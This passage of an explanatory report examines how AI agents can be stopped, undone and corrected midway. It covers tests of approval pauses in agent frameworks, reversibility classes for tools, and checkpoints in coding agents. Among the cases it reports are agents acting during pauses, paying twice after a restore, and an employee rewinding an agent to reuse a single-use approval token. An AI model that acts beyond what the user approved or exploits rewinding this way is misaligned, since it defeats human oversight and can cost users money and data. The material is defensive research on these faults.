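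The protocols are not to blame for all of this. No standard can recall a message that has already been sent, and there may be good reason to let a server finish a delicate operation. The larger problem is that an acknowledgment of the stop request can look the same to the user as confirmation that the agent has stopped.

### Four things that "stop" ought to mean

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether the stop controls in six open-source agent frameworks do what their names suggest. Khan set out four guarantees that a user would reasonably assume:

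- While a run is paused for approval, no action that the pause is meant to hold back takes place.
- An action that the user rejects never happens.
- When a run resumes, no action happens twice.
- Once the user has been told that a run is cancelled or has timed out, none of its actions takes effect.

An action counts as done once the tool can no longer undo it, for instance when it has handed an email over for delivery. The frameworks don't formally guarantee any of this. Khan infers the guarantees from the names of the controls, practitioners' advice and the frameworks' documentation. LangGraph's documentation, for example, describes the approval feature as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input".

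The basic tests used no AI model, so the results depended only on the framework. Khan wrote a very small program for each control, had it log every action, and decided beforehand what would count as a failure. Each result was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

The most serious failure occurs when an agent does two things at once. Suppose Marta's agent wants to answer a client and delete the junk in the same step. The reply needs her approval, so that branch of the work pauses, but the other branch carries on:

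```
time    ------------------------------------------------------->

reply   asks Marta ......... waits ......... Marta refuses: not sent
junk    deletes 300 messages: done before Marta can answer
```

Marta sees that the agent is waiting for her and assumes it has stopped. By the time she refuses, perhaps because she noticed that the agent misunderstood the whole task, the junk and her supplier's invoice are already gone. Answering faster wouldn't help, because the second branch finishes before the framework hands control back to the program that could deliver her answer. In one demonstration, a real web request arrived 512 milliseconds before a scripted refusal.

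All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action had this fault. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for feedback only after a tool has run. The other failures were less uniform:

| Framework | Acts during an approval pause | Repeats an action on resuming | Acts after cancellation | Acts after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
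| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No approval beforehand | No result | Yes | No, but reports the timeout only after the action |

LangGraph repeats actions because it resumes by rerunning the interrupted part of the program from the beginning. If that part sent an email before asking for approval, the email goes out again. LangGraph's documentation mentions this behaviour. The three frameworks that passed keep a record of what they have completed.

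Whether a cancelled action still went ahead depended on how the tool was written and which framework ran it, and a user can't see either from the stop button. In Python, a framework could cleanly cancel a tool that regularly gives control back to the main program, but not one running on a worker thread. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even a tool that regularly gives back control still acted after the cancellation.

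The differences between frameworks suggest much of the trouble is avoidable. OpenAI's kit, for example, doesn't let developers set a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, so they learn about the problem before users do.

#### How far the approval failure reaches

Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph to find out which actions still run during a pause. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request, but on another branch, ran while the workflow was paused. None of the 331 parallel actions due in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that came after the request on its own branch.

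An approval prompt therefore does block the action it covers. I doubt many users would take "paused" to allow the junk deletion, though a developer could fairly argue from the code that the framework was right to carry it out because nobody had asked for approval of it. The fault matters most to someone who refuses because the whole plan is wrong.

The failure also needs a model that asks for several tool calls at once. To see how often that happens, Khan ran four models through LangGraph on three tasks chosen because they tend to provoke it. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action took effect during the approval pause:

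| Model | Runs that acted during the pause, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

Whenever a model bundled its calls in this way, the action went ahead, because Khan's program always put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another. The 215 runs therefore measure how often models bundle calls on these tasks. Newer models may behave differently, though the fault in the framework would remain.

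The problem looks much rarer on ordinary tasks. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o and Claude used tools on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. In 71 of those turns, the model requested an action that would need approval, but it never requested a harmless lookup in the same turn. The models mostly looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time. GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in 9 of the 52 turns where it requested any, while Claude never did.

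The type of task seems to matter a lot. When Khan wrote tasks with two independent actions, such as releasing software and telling colleagues about it, GPT-4o requested both actions at once in all 500 runs. Tasks with more than one consequential action aren't unusual. In τ-bench, the reference solutions for 45 of the 115 shop tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks contain at least two.

Khan also searched public bug reports and found 13 direct reports of related failures, including cancelled work that ran to the end. None described an action that took effect while the user was deciding. Such cases may be rare, or users may not notice them, and we can't tell which from the reports.

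#### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every tool must check with before it acts. SoundGate allows the action, holds it for approval, or refuses it. It refuses if the user has rejected the action, the run has been cancelled, or the same action has already gone through. Other branches can keep reading and computing while an action is on hold. A developer adds about 20 lines of code to route tools through SoundGate and doesn't have to change the framework.

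With the gate in place, no agent acted during the pause in any of the 1,200 live runs. Khan also tested whether the gate interfered with legitimate work, using 20 customer service conversations in which it approved every action immediately. All 20 actions went through, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds each, in conversations that typically lasted more than half a minute. A version that saves its decisions to disk to survive a crash takes roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. Both delays are far shorter than the time a person needs to read an approval prompt.

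The gate's main weakness is that it controls only the tools connected to it. If a developer forgets to connect one, that tool acts unchecked, unless the operating system also blocks its other routes to the outside. Finding every tool that needs connecting in a large product is probably the scheme's main burden. If the gate breaks down, all the actions it controls have to wait, which is sensible for payments but could be a nuisance for routine filing. The gate also can't recall an action it has already released.

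### When stopping at once does harm

Stopping an agent instantly can leave things worse than letting it finish or never starting it. Suppose an agent is splitting the name field in a customer database into first name and surname. If the user stops it halfway, some records may be in the new format and others in the old, and the firm's other programs may be unable to read either reliably. Some databases can treat the whole change as a single transaction, which either completes or is undone entirely, but an agent that changes the records through many separate calls doesn't get that protection.

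Card payments have a similar problem because shops often process them in two stages. Authorisation reserves the money, and capture later takes it. Khan points out that if the user approves the authorisation and then rejects the capture, the authorisation remains in place. The customer hasn't paid, but may be unable to spend the reserved money. The gate can hold each stage separately, but it can't make the two succeed or fail together.

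These cases are a good argument against cutting every tool off in mid-call. They are a much weaker argument against a stop button, because a system can handle the work in progress in several ways:

| Policy | Where it works well | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | Reading, drafting and other work that is harmless to abandon | A migration or payment may be left half finished |
| Finish the current step | Short actions, such as sending one email | A single step may delete 2,000 messages |
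| Stop at the next safe point | Long jobs that divide into complete batches | The tool's author must build in safe points, and the user has to wait |

Under all three policies, the control loop can block anything new from starting as soon as the user clicks. The policies differ only in how they handle calls already under way. Stopping those at the next safe point is usually best if that point comes soon. An agent that moves newsletters in batches of 50 can finish the current batch, record where it got to and stop. Marta then has at most 50 more messages to move back.

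In Khan's test of Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably, whether a tool stopped when cancelled depended on how its author had written it. A tool that regularly reported its progress received the cancellation and stopped before taking its action. An otherwise identical tool that made no reports took its action after the program that started it had already received the cancellation. The best argument for relying on the tool to stop itself, as MCP's cooperative approach does, is that the tool is often the only program with enough information to find a safe place to stop.

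But a cooperative stop needs a limit, or the agent could finish the whole job before stopping. MCP advises developers to set a maximum time for every request, even when the tool keeps reporting progress. Users also need a way to stop the agent immediately when the current step is causing damage. If an agent is erasing the wrong drive, for example, the user would rather have the deletion half finished than complete. GitHub's distinction between Esc and Ctrl+C is a reasonable model, with one control for an orderly stop and another for an immediate one.

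The interface should also show "Stopping" until the work has ended. MCP recommends that applications indicate when a user has requested cancellation, but a label that changes to "Stopped" too early is worse than none. After a forced stop, the user needs a list of which actions finished, which never began and which have an unknown outcome. Without it, nobody can safely repair a half-finished migration or know whether to resend a payment.

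## What can be undone after an agent has acted?

Undo in a word processor works because the program keeps a list of every change and can carry out the opposite of each one. Prakash and Knister's *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems* calls this list the history list. If a user deletes the tenth character of a document, the program records which character it was so that it can put it back. Each press of "undo" reverses the most recent change that hasn't already been undone.

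With linear undo, a user who wants to reverse something from ten minutes ago must also undo everything done since. In *A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects*, Berlage proposed selective undo, which reverses a single earlier command "if that is meaningful" in the current state of the document.

Undoing an earlier command but not the later ones can put an object in a state it was never in before. Prakash and Knister describe a circle with a radius of 6. One command doubles the radius to 12, and a second sets it to 4. If the user undoes only the doubling, by halving the radius, the circle ends up with a radius of 2. Undoing both commands gives 6 if the second command is undone first, and 12 if the doubling is undone first.

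When two people edit the same document, the program also has to decide whose change to reverse. In *Moving Between Contexts*, Dix explains a model of this problem that he developed with Gregory Abowd. Alison makes a change, Brian makes another, and then Alison presses undo. Global undo would reverse Brian's change because it came last, while local undo would reverse Alison's, which is what she expects. Abowd and Dix found that local undo has a clear meaning when the two changes commute, which means that making them in the opposite order would produce the same document. The program can then treat Alison's change as the last one. But if Brian has rewritten the sentence Alison added, swapping the order makes no sense. Prakash and Knister's editor detects such conflicts and won't undo the earlier change until someone has undone the later one.

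Even a person working alone is in Alison's position when they use an agent, because the user and the agent may both be changing the same files. Agents also can't rely on every command having an inverse, as these editors could. Their tools come from many different companies, and many of those tools have no inverse.

### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions by what it would take to reverse them:

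| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action doesn't change anything outside the agent | Reading a file |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
| Compensable | No exact inverse exists, but a further action leads to an acceptable state | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Deleting the only copy of some data |

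Zhai and colleagues call the first class "idempotent", meaning actions that only read. This is confusing because in computing the word normally means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once, which is also true of some actions that change things, such as switching a setting on.

One of their test tasks is arranging a trip. Suppose Marta asks her agent to organise a visit to a client in Berlin, and the client moves the meeting to Vienna after the agent has finished. With separate payment tools for the flight and the hotel, the agent has twelve tools:

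| Tools | Class | What the move to Vienna requires |
|---|---|---|
| Search flights, search hotels, check visa rules | Idempotent | Nothing |
| Draft the itinerary, packing list and expense report | Reversible | Deleting three drafts |
| Send the itinerary, book the flight, book the hotel, notify colleagues | Compensable | Two corrections and two cancellations, perhaps with fees |
| Pay for the flight, pay for the hotel | Irreversible | Marta can't get the money back |

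Zhai and colleagues define the reversibility ratio of a task as the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible. Here it is

ρ = (3 + 3) / 12 = 0.5.

An operator can calculate this ratio, ρ, before the run starts and use it to decide what to install. But the ratio counts tools rather than steps, so it is the same whether an agent searches for flights forty times and pays once or pays forty times. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of *n* steps should contain at least (1 − ρ)*n* steps with unavoidable costs, but this holds only if the agent uses its compensable and irreversible tools at least in proportion to their number. The ratio also gives a $5 payment the same weight as a $50,000 one.

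The paper's main result concerns a user who changes their mind during a run. Among earlier actions that conflict with the new request, an idempotent action needs no correction, a reversible one needs only its inverse, and a compensable one always needs some compensation. If any conflicting action is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new request. The proof is very short because each part follows from the definition of its class, but the result is useful because it means that a better model can't reduce the correction needed once the agent has acted.

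Zhai and colleagues also tested the effect with simulated tools and the model DeepSeek-V3. In one condition, the agent responded to a change of plan by undoing whatever it could and starting again. A separate copy of the model scored the results out of 5, and the average fell from 3.93 when all the tools were idempotent (safe to repeat) or reversible to 2.67 when only a quarter were. The average score for an agent that knew about the change from the start also fell with the less reversible tools, from 3.89 to 3.36, so some of the decline came from harder tasks.

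An action's class depends on the circumstances as well as the tool. If Marta's firm buys refundable fares, paying for the flight is compensable. Zhai and colleagues also call sending an email compensable, because the agent can send a correction. That is reasonable if the email gave the wrong date, but if the agent sent one client another client's accounts, a correction can't undo the disclosure.

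### How many tools have no way back

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, take the stricter view of email. They classify any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. They sorted 536 tools from 20 MCP servers into five classes:

| Class | What recovery takes | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the earlier state | 31 |
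| R2, compensable | A further action with a limited, known cost | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | 115 |

Most tools only read. Of the 203 that change something, 115 (57%) are in R4. That share probably overstates the danger of a typical call, because each tool's basic label reflects the broadest thing it can do. Waghmare and Sufi add rules that lower the class for narrower uses, such as asking a file tool for a preview of an edit.

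An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- The user or agent responsible can write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

A log of an agent's actions isn't enough to undo them. It may show Marta exactly which access rights the agent removed from a shared folder, but she can't restore them if only an administrator can grant them.

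The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance. To check them, Sufi rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Of these ratings, 75 (51%) matched the original labels, 67 were more severe and six were less severe. That is a poor match even for one person's AI-assisted ratings, which Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge are not independent agreement.

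The disagreement was mostly in the middle of the scale. Sufi's ratings matched the labels for 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4, but for only 1 of 31 in R1. Because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool, it understated the overall agreement, which is about 74% when each class is weighted by its size. But mistakes matter most in R1, because the suggested policy lets an agent carry out R1 actions first and tell the user afterwards. The count of 115 irreversible tools therefore seems more trustworthy than the claim that any particular tool's actions can be safely undone.

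### When undo erases somebody else's work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether some of these undo methods work. In one test, an agent edited a text file and another writer then changed a separate paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring the saved copy of the whole file removed both the agent's edit and the other writer's.

A three-way merge did better. It compared the saved original, the agent's version and the current file, and removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

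In the more worrying database test, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Dropping the table to undo the agent's action also deleted that row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a check that compared only those two states would have reported a perfect recovery.

In Git, the version control system most programmers use, the usual way to undo an agent's commit (a saved set of changes) is to remove the branch's latest commit. When a colleague had committed after the agent, this removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's, though the colleague's file stayed on disk.

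A program can avoid much of this by checking before it restores anything. In another database test, the program restored a value only if the agent's change was still in place. If someone had changed the value since, the program left the newer one alone. These were small tests with invented data, and no two changes happened at the same time. They show that the damage can happen, but not how often it does.

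An agent's later commitments can make a rollback wrong even when nobody else has touched the data. *DART* (2026) distinguishes a restore that is mechanically possible from one that is still valid given what the agent has done since. If Marta's agent picks Thursday for a meeting and sends the invitations, it can restore her calendar to its earlier state, but the six people it invited will still expect to see her on Thursday.

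Whether an action can be undone sometimes depends on the program the agent is using. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web forms, closed the tab without saving and then reopened it through the browser. Chromium and Firefox restored text typed in a plain text box, but Safari didn't. All three lost text typed in an editor that supports formatting. An agent that closes a tab to tidy up may therefore destroy unsaved writing that the user can't recover by reopening the tab.

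### What checkpoints save

Coding agents mostly change text files, and files are cheap to copy. Many of these agents save checkpoints automatically, so that the user can return to an earlier state. The products differ a lot in what they save:

| Agent | When it saves a checkpoint | What a rollback may not restore |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Before each user prompt | Changes made by shell commands and most subagents |
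| Replit Agent | At milestones during development | Databases, unless the user restores them separately or selects that option |
| Kilo Code | Before and after each call to the model | Files that the project has told Git to ignore |
| Hermes Agent | Before file edits and destructive shell commands, if the user has switched checkpoints on | Files over 10 MB and files inside containers |

In Claude Code, the user can rewind the files, the conversation or both to an earlier checkpoint. According to Anthropic, checkpoints cover edits made with the agent's own editing tools, but rewinding generally won't restore a file that the agent changed through a shell command. Users don't usually choose which method the agent uses, and the changed file looks the same either way, so they could easily assume that a checkpoint covers everything. Anthropic describes checkpoints as a quick recovery method and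 advises users to keep using Git.

Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* says each checkpoint includes the contents of the database. But a rollback doesn't change the database unless the user selects an extra option, which restores only the development copy. Users have to restore the live database separately. Leaving the database unchanged is a sensible default because customers may have entered new data since the checkpoint, but it can result in old code running against a newer database. Users can also roll forward again if they went back too far.

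Kilo Code's *Checkpoints* explains that the program saves a snapshot at every step but lets users return only to the point before one of their own messages. If the agent made ten good edits and one bad one in response to a single message, reverting removes all eleven. Reverting also overwrites unsaved changes in the workspace. The program may delete snapshots after seven days, even if a conversation still refers to them. Once a snapshot is deleted, going back to it rewinds only the conversation, and a banner warns that the agent's changes are still on disk.

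Hermes Agent protects the user's own work better. According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, the agent records what it last wrote to each file. If the file has changed since, a rollback skips it and lists it as one of the user's edits, unless the user asks for a full restore. The program also takes a snapshot before rolling back, so the user can reverse the rollback. But checkpoints are off by default, because they take up space and "most users never use /rollback". Even if that is true, people rarely know in advance that they will need a checkpoint.

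Running several agents at once brings back Alison and Brian's problem. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected reports of faults in 12 agent products and frameworks, including complaints from Cursor users that undoing one agent's work also reverted the work of unrelated agents.

Rollback is uncommon outside coding tools. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, and called rollback "the rarest capability" in the cycle of storing and using that information.

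### A restored agent may act twice

Restoring a checkpoint on the user's computer cannot reverse a payment. It can even cause a second one, because the agent resumes from a point before it made the first.

Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that sends $500 to Bob. It attaches a unique reference to the transfer so that the bank can recognise and reject a repeat. After the transfer goes through, the agent asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt, and the service's malformed reply crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from just before the transfer, so the agent has no record of having paid. It pays again but generates a different reference, so the bank treats the payment as a new transfer and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

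An ordinary program would have sent the same reference again, and the bank would have caught the duplicate. Language models often word a request slightly differently the second time, even at settings meant to remove randomness. Zheng and colleagues tested this by running Claude Code with the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten without a restore did. Ten runs with one model are too few to show how often this happens in practice, but the mechanism is clear. The problem goes further than the repeated actions Khan found in LangGraph, because here the bank had a check against duplicates and it failed.

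A dishonest user can exploit rewinding too. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use token. An employee lets the agent delete the data, rewinds the agent to just after the approval, and tells it to delete a different customer's data with the same token. Zheng and colleagues tried this twice against a server that checked only whether the token was genuine, and it worked both times. It failed when the server kept a list of used tokens. Servers should keep such a list, because it solves the problem without taking rewind away from honest users.

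Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, which would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible action. After a restore, a second AI model would compare each new request with the log. If the agent requested the same payment again, ACRFence would return the recorded result without paying. If the request differed in substance, for example in the recipient, ACRFence would block the payment until someone explicitly started a new branch of the work. Zheng and colleagues had not built ACRFence when they published, and they note that the second model could misjudge a request or be tricked. A simpler safeguard for payments would be to have ordinary code derive the reference from the invoice number, so that the model can't invent a new one.

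### An agent that rewinds itself

The agent can also use rollback to recover from its own mistakes. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a tool for returning to any earlier checkpoint when they were stuck. The tool restores both the files and the agent's conversation to that checkpoint. It then adds a note that the agent wrote before going back, explaining what it tried and why it failed.

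They tested it on 82 long engineering tasks, each with an ordered list of requirements that the agent couldn't see. After every failed submission, the agent learned only which requirement it had missed first. The table gives the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs:

| Strategy after a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
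| Start again, with notes on earlier attempts | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

In one task, the agent had to repair a software library and catalogue some image files, including six deliberately damaged ones that had to stay damaged. It repaired the library, but then ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. An agent that carried on could not recreate the originals exactly. One that started again got the files back but lost its repairs, and failed in 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before it ran the catalogue program, kept the repairs and completed the task.

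Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had already failed and let the agent try again from the same point. It finished 30% of them with AgentRewind and 8% without it.

The most useful finding for designers is that restoring only the conversation can be worse than not rewinding at all. In a test that switched off parts of AgentRewind, GPT-5.4 completed 43.9% of the tasks when only the conversation was restored, compared with 62.2% with no rewinding. The agent was working from a conversation that no longer matched the files. Restoring only the files gave 65.9%, which is only slightly better than not rewinding. Several coding tools let users restore one without the other, and Anthropic notes that the file rewind in its kit for building agents leaves the conversation unchanged. There are good reasons to offer the choice, but a user who rewinds only the conversation should at least tell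 the agent that the files still contain the later changes.

These results come from tasks that Zhuang and colleagues assembled themselves, with an automatic check that alerted the agent when it had failed. Marta's inbox has no such check. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of programming tasks, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. AgentRewind also restores only the files in the agent's workspace, so it can't reverse a request the agent has sent to another service.

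### Compensation and the saga pattern

For actions in other people's systems, the agent needs compensation, a later action that makes up for an earlier one without erasing it. The standard way to organise compensation is the saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987 for databases. Zhai and colleagues note that their own four classes mirror it.

A saga divides a long job into steps and pairs each one with an action that compensates for it. If a step fails, the program works backwards through the steps that succeeded:

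```
book flight ---> book hotel ---> register for conference

|

fails

|
cancel flight <--- cancel hotel <---------+
```

Marta then has no flight or hotel, which is better than having both without the conference. But the cancellations don't undo everything. The airline may keep a fee, and the hotel may have turned away another guest while it was holding her room. A single database transaction would have hidden the unfinished steps from everyone else until they had all succeeded, but a saga can't do that because the airline and the hotel run separate systems.

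Someone has to work out the compensating actions before the run starts, and the agent needs permission to use them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats permission for an action as permission to compensate for it as well. Without such a rule, an operator might let an agent book hotels but not cancel them, and a failed trip would leave Marta with a room she didn't need. According to the paper, rollback is the part of its design furthest beyond what current systems can do. Rollback is even harder when several agents work at once, since compensating for one agent's action may interfere with another's.

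Compensation can fail too. If the hotel's deadline for free cancellation passed an hour ago, the agent has to decide whether to pay the full price or leave the room booked, and it should probably ask Marta. The agent can make this less likely by doing its steps in a good order. Conference places often run out, so it should register before booking anything else, provided it can cancel the registration.

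### Making undo possible beforehand

The difficulty of reversing an action is largely fixed once the agent has taken it. Zhai and colleagues therefore recommend changing the tools so that actions are reversible by default, and ordering the work so that irreversible steps come late.

The simplest change is to make the agent's "delete" tool move data to a trash folder, where it can be restored for as long as the folder keeps it. The agent shouldn't be able to empty the folder, and the copies should be stored where the same mistake can't delete them. PocketOS had backups, but they were in the volume that the agent deleted. A trash folder is the wrong choice when data must be permanently deleted, as with a leaked password or a customer's request for erasure.

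The equivalent for messages is to let the agent write drafts but not send them. A draft stays in Marta's account, so no outsider sees it and she can freely change or discard it. But she has to read and send a dozen replies when she gets back, which is some of the work she wanted to hand over.

Delayed sending saves her that work. The mail program queues each message with a send time, and the server sends it then unless someone removes it first. The message hasn't left yet, so cancelling it doesn't require a recall. The same method works for payments, public posts and deletions. Railway, for example, extended its 48-hour deletion delay to requests made by programs.

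A ten-second delay before sending is enough for a person who spots a mistake just after clicking "send", but it's useless to someone whose agent is writing emails while they have lunch. An agent's messages should wait until the user has had a real chance to look at them, perhaps until half an hour after Marta opens the list of waiting messages. The stop button also has to hold or empty the queue, or messages could go out an hour after she thought she had stopped the agent. Urgent replies need a shorter delay or her immediate attention. Whether a delay can replace asking for approval depends on how carefully people check what is waiting.

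Programmers can have the agent work in an isolated copy of the project, called a worktree in Git, which is a second working folder with its own branch. Whatever the agent changes there, the user can either merge the result or delete the copy. Nous Research recommends a separate worktree for each session, with checkpoints as an extra layer. Kilo Code keeps each worktree's snapshots separate so that agents working in parallel don't interfere with one another. The user may still have to resolve conflicts when merging, but can do so before the agent's changes reach anyone else's work.

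An agent can't work on an isolated copy of an airline or a client. For Marta's trip, it can instead do all the searching and drafting first, hold the itinerary as a draft, choose bookings with free cancellation and leave the payments until last. If the client moves the meeting to Vienna before the agent pays, Marta loses very little. But waiting may also lose her the cheap fare that the agent found at noon.

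## Can a user correct an agent midway without losing the work?

Suppose Marta's agent has spent fifty minutes arranging her trip to Berlin and needs ten more, and she suspects it is booking the wrong week. If her only control is a stop button that discards the run, pressing it may waste fifty minutes of work, while waiting takes only ten more. She'll probably wait, and the agent will pay for the flight. Leaving irreversible steps until last is still good advice, but it means she has the most work to lose just before those steps.

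Zhai and colleagues describe the same choice between waiting for a result that may be wrong and interrupting the agent and losing all progress. They say users face this choice with every current agent, which is too strong. In *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), OpenAI told users that they could steer, or redirect, its coding agent while it worked, "without losing context".

### How a correction reaches the agent

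To steer an agent, a user needs a message box that stays open while the agent works. The agent reads a new message, including a typed "stop", only when the control loop next calls the model.

GitHub's *Steering and queueing*, a guide for developers who build on Copilot, distinguishes steering, which corrects the agent while it works, from queueing, which holds the message until the agent has finished its current request. A new task such as "Then find a restaurant" can safely wait in a queue, but if the user queued a correction such as "It's the week after", the agent would read it after paying for the wrong flight.

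Products differ in which they do by default, according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, Kiro's *Queue steering*, Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages* and a reply on Cursor's user forum, *Cursor's queued message doesn't work well with Codex models*:

| Product | When the agent reads a message sent during a run |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | When the running tool calls finish |
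| OpenClaw | After the current batch of tool calls |
| Kiro | At the next safe point in the run |
| Replit Agent | As it continues working |
| Copilot's developer kit | After it finishes the current request |
| Cursor | After it finishes the current request |

Even the keyboard shortcuts conflict between products. Ctrl+Enter sends a message to the agent at once in Cursor, but makes the message wait in Replit with the default settings.

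Claude Code has a key for sending queued messages immediately, but a running shell command usually continues in the background while the model reads them. To stop the command, the user has to press Esc. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the program then sends any queued messages, so the agent may start working again when the user wanted it to stop.

OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering*, written for developers using the GPT-6 models, warns that an "accepted" message has only been queued. A correction sent while the agent is waiting for approval of a payment stays in the queue, so Marta can't refuse the payment just by typing "wrong week". She also has to answer the approval prompt. A dropped connection may also lose the correction, so OpenAI advises developers to keep their own record of what users sent.

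An interface should therefore show whether the agent has read a correction. Claude Code displays each message in grey until the model starts responding to it. Both Claude Code and Replit also let users take back queued messages.

### Looking again before carrying on

An agent can read a correction and still act on outdated information. While Marta's email agent is archiving newsletters, she might move three of them back to the inbox and type "keep the tax ones". If the agent resumes from the list it made earlier, it will archive those three again.

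Claude Code's editing tool guards against overwriting a user's changes. It replaces one exact piece of text with another. If the user has changed the file since the agent last read it, the edit goes through only if the text to be replaced still matches exactly, and either it appears only once or the agent has asked to replace every copy. Otherwise, Anthropic says, the agent has to read the file again. The check applies only to the editing tool, not to a shell command that overwrites the whole file.

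Agents that work through web pages have to recheck the page themselves after a user corrects them. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The agent had already filled in a starting point and clicked "Go" when the user added that the journey should start from Randyland, a local art museum. In the failed run, the agent left the old address in the "From" box and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the address, had the map recalculate and then answered.

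### Corrections on 165 web tasks

The map task comes from InterruptBench, which Zou and colleagues published in April 2026. It uses 165 tasks on five test websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and a map. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each request to make it incomplete, mistaken or too restrictive, then wrote a message to correct it. The researchers checked every message by hand.

The agent first carried out the faulty request to the end, which showed how many actions it took. The researchers then replayed that run, inserted the user's message 60% of the way through and let the agent continue. A run succeeded if the result satisfied the corrected request. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the six models:

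| Interruption | What the message does | Success with the message | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Supplies a missing detail | 55% | 13% |
| Revision | Corrects a mistake | 54% | 2% |
| Retraction | Drops an unnecessary condition | 52% | 30% |

Most of the successes came quickly. On additions, Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of the tasks within ten actions of the message and about 55% within thirty. The thirty-action figures for the other models were about 44% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 38% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 30% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 26% for Qwen3 and 23% for Mistral Large 3.

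The extra effort was mostly deliberation. Compared with runs without the addition, Opus 4.5 generated an average of 138 more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), an 8% increase, and took one fewer action. Haiku 4.5 generated about 1,700 more tokens, a 44% increase, with almost no change in the number of actions. It generated most of these extra tokens on tasks that it failed with or without the addition.

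Correcting an agent later in a task did not always lower its success rate. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 47% of the tasks when the correction came a fifth of the way through and on 57% when it came four fifths of the way through. Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 47% to 42%.

These figures don't measure how much harm an interruption does, because the comparison runs never received the correction. Opus 4.5 might have failed many of the same tasks even with the right request from the start. *SteerSearch* (2026) makes this comparison for questions that require several searches. Models trained only on single questions did worse when parts of the question arrived while they were working than when they received it all at once.

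InterruptBench is also easier than much real work in one respect, since its messages never make the agent's earlier progress worthless. But newer models have replaced all six that Zou and colleagues tested, and would probably score higher.

### Going back only as far as the conflict

When a correction contradicts something the agent has already done, somebody has to decide how much of the work to keep. Zhai and colleagues propose an algorithm for this, the Revision Absorber. The agent works normally until a message arrives, and then the algorithm does the following:

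1. It goes through the agent's actions from the beginning and looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible one that conflicts with the revised request. A language model judges each candidate.
2. From that action onwards, it undoes the reversible actions and compensates for the compensable ones. If it meets an irreversible action, it needs a separate fallback.
3. It cuts the conversation back to just before the conflict and has the agent plan the rest again under the revised request.

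Everything before the conflict stays. If nothing conflicts, the agent carries on with the new instruction.

One test task is planning an event. Suppose Marta asks for an office dinner. In its first eight steps, the agent searches for venues and caterers and drafts a plan, a budget and a guest list. In the ninth, it sends her manager a proposal for an indoor dinner. Marta then types "make it an outdoor barbecue". The algorithm leaves the first eight steps as they are, because they were only searches and drafts. The proposal conflicts with the new request, so the agent sends a correction and plans the bookings for a barbecue. A full restart would also correct the proposal, but it would delete the drafts and repeat the searches.

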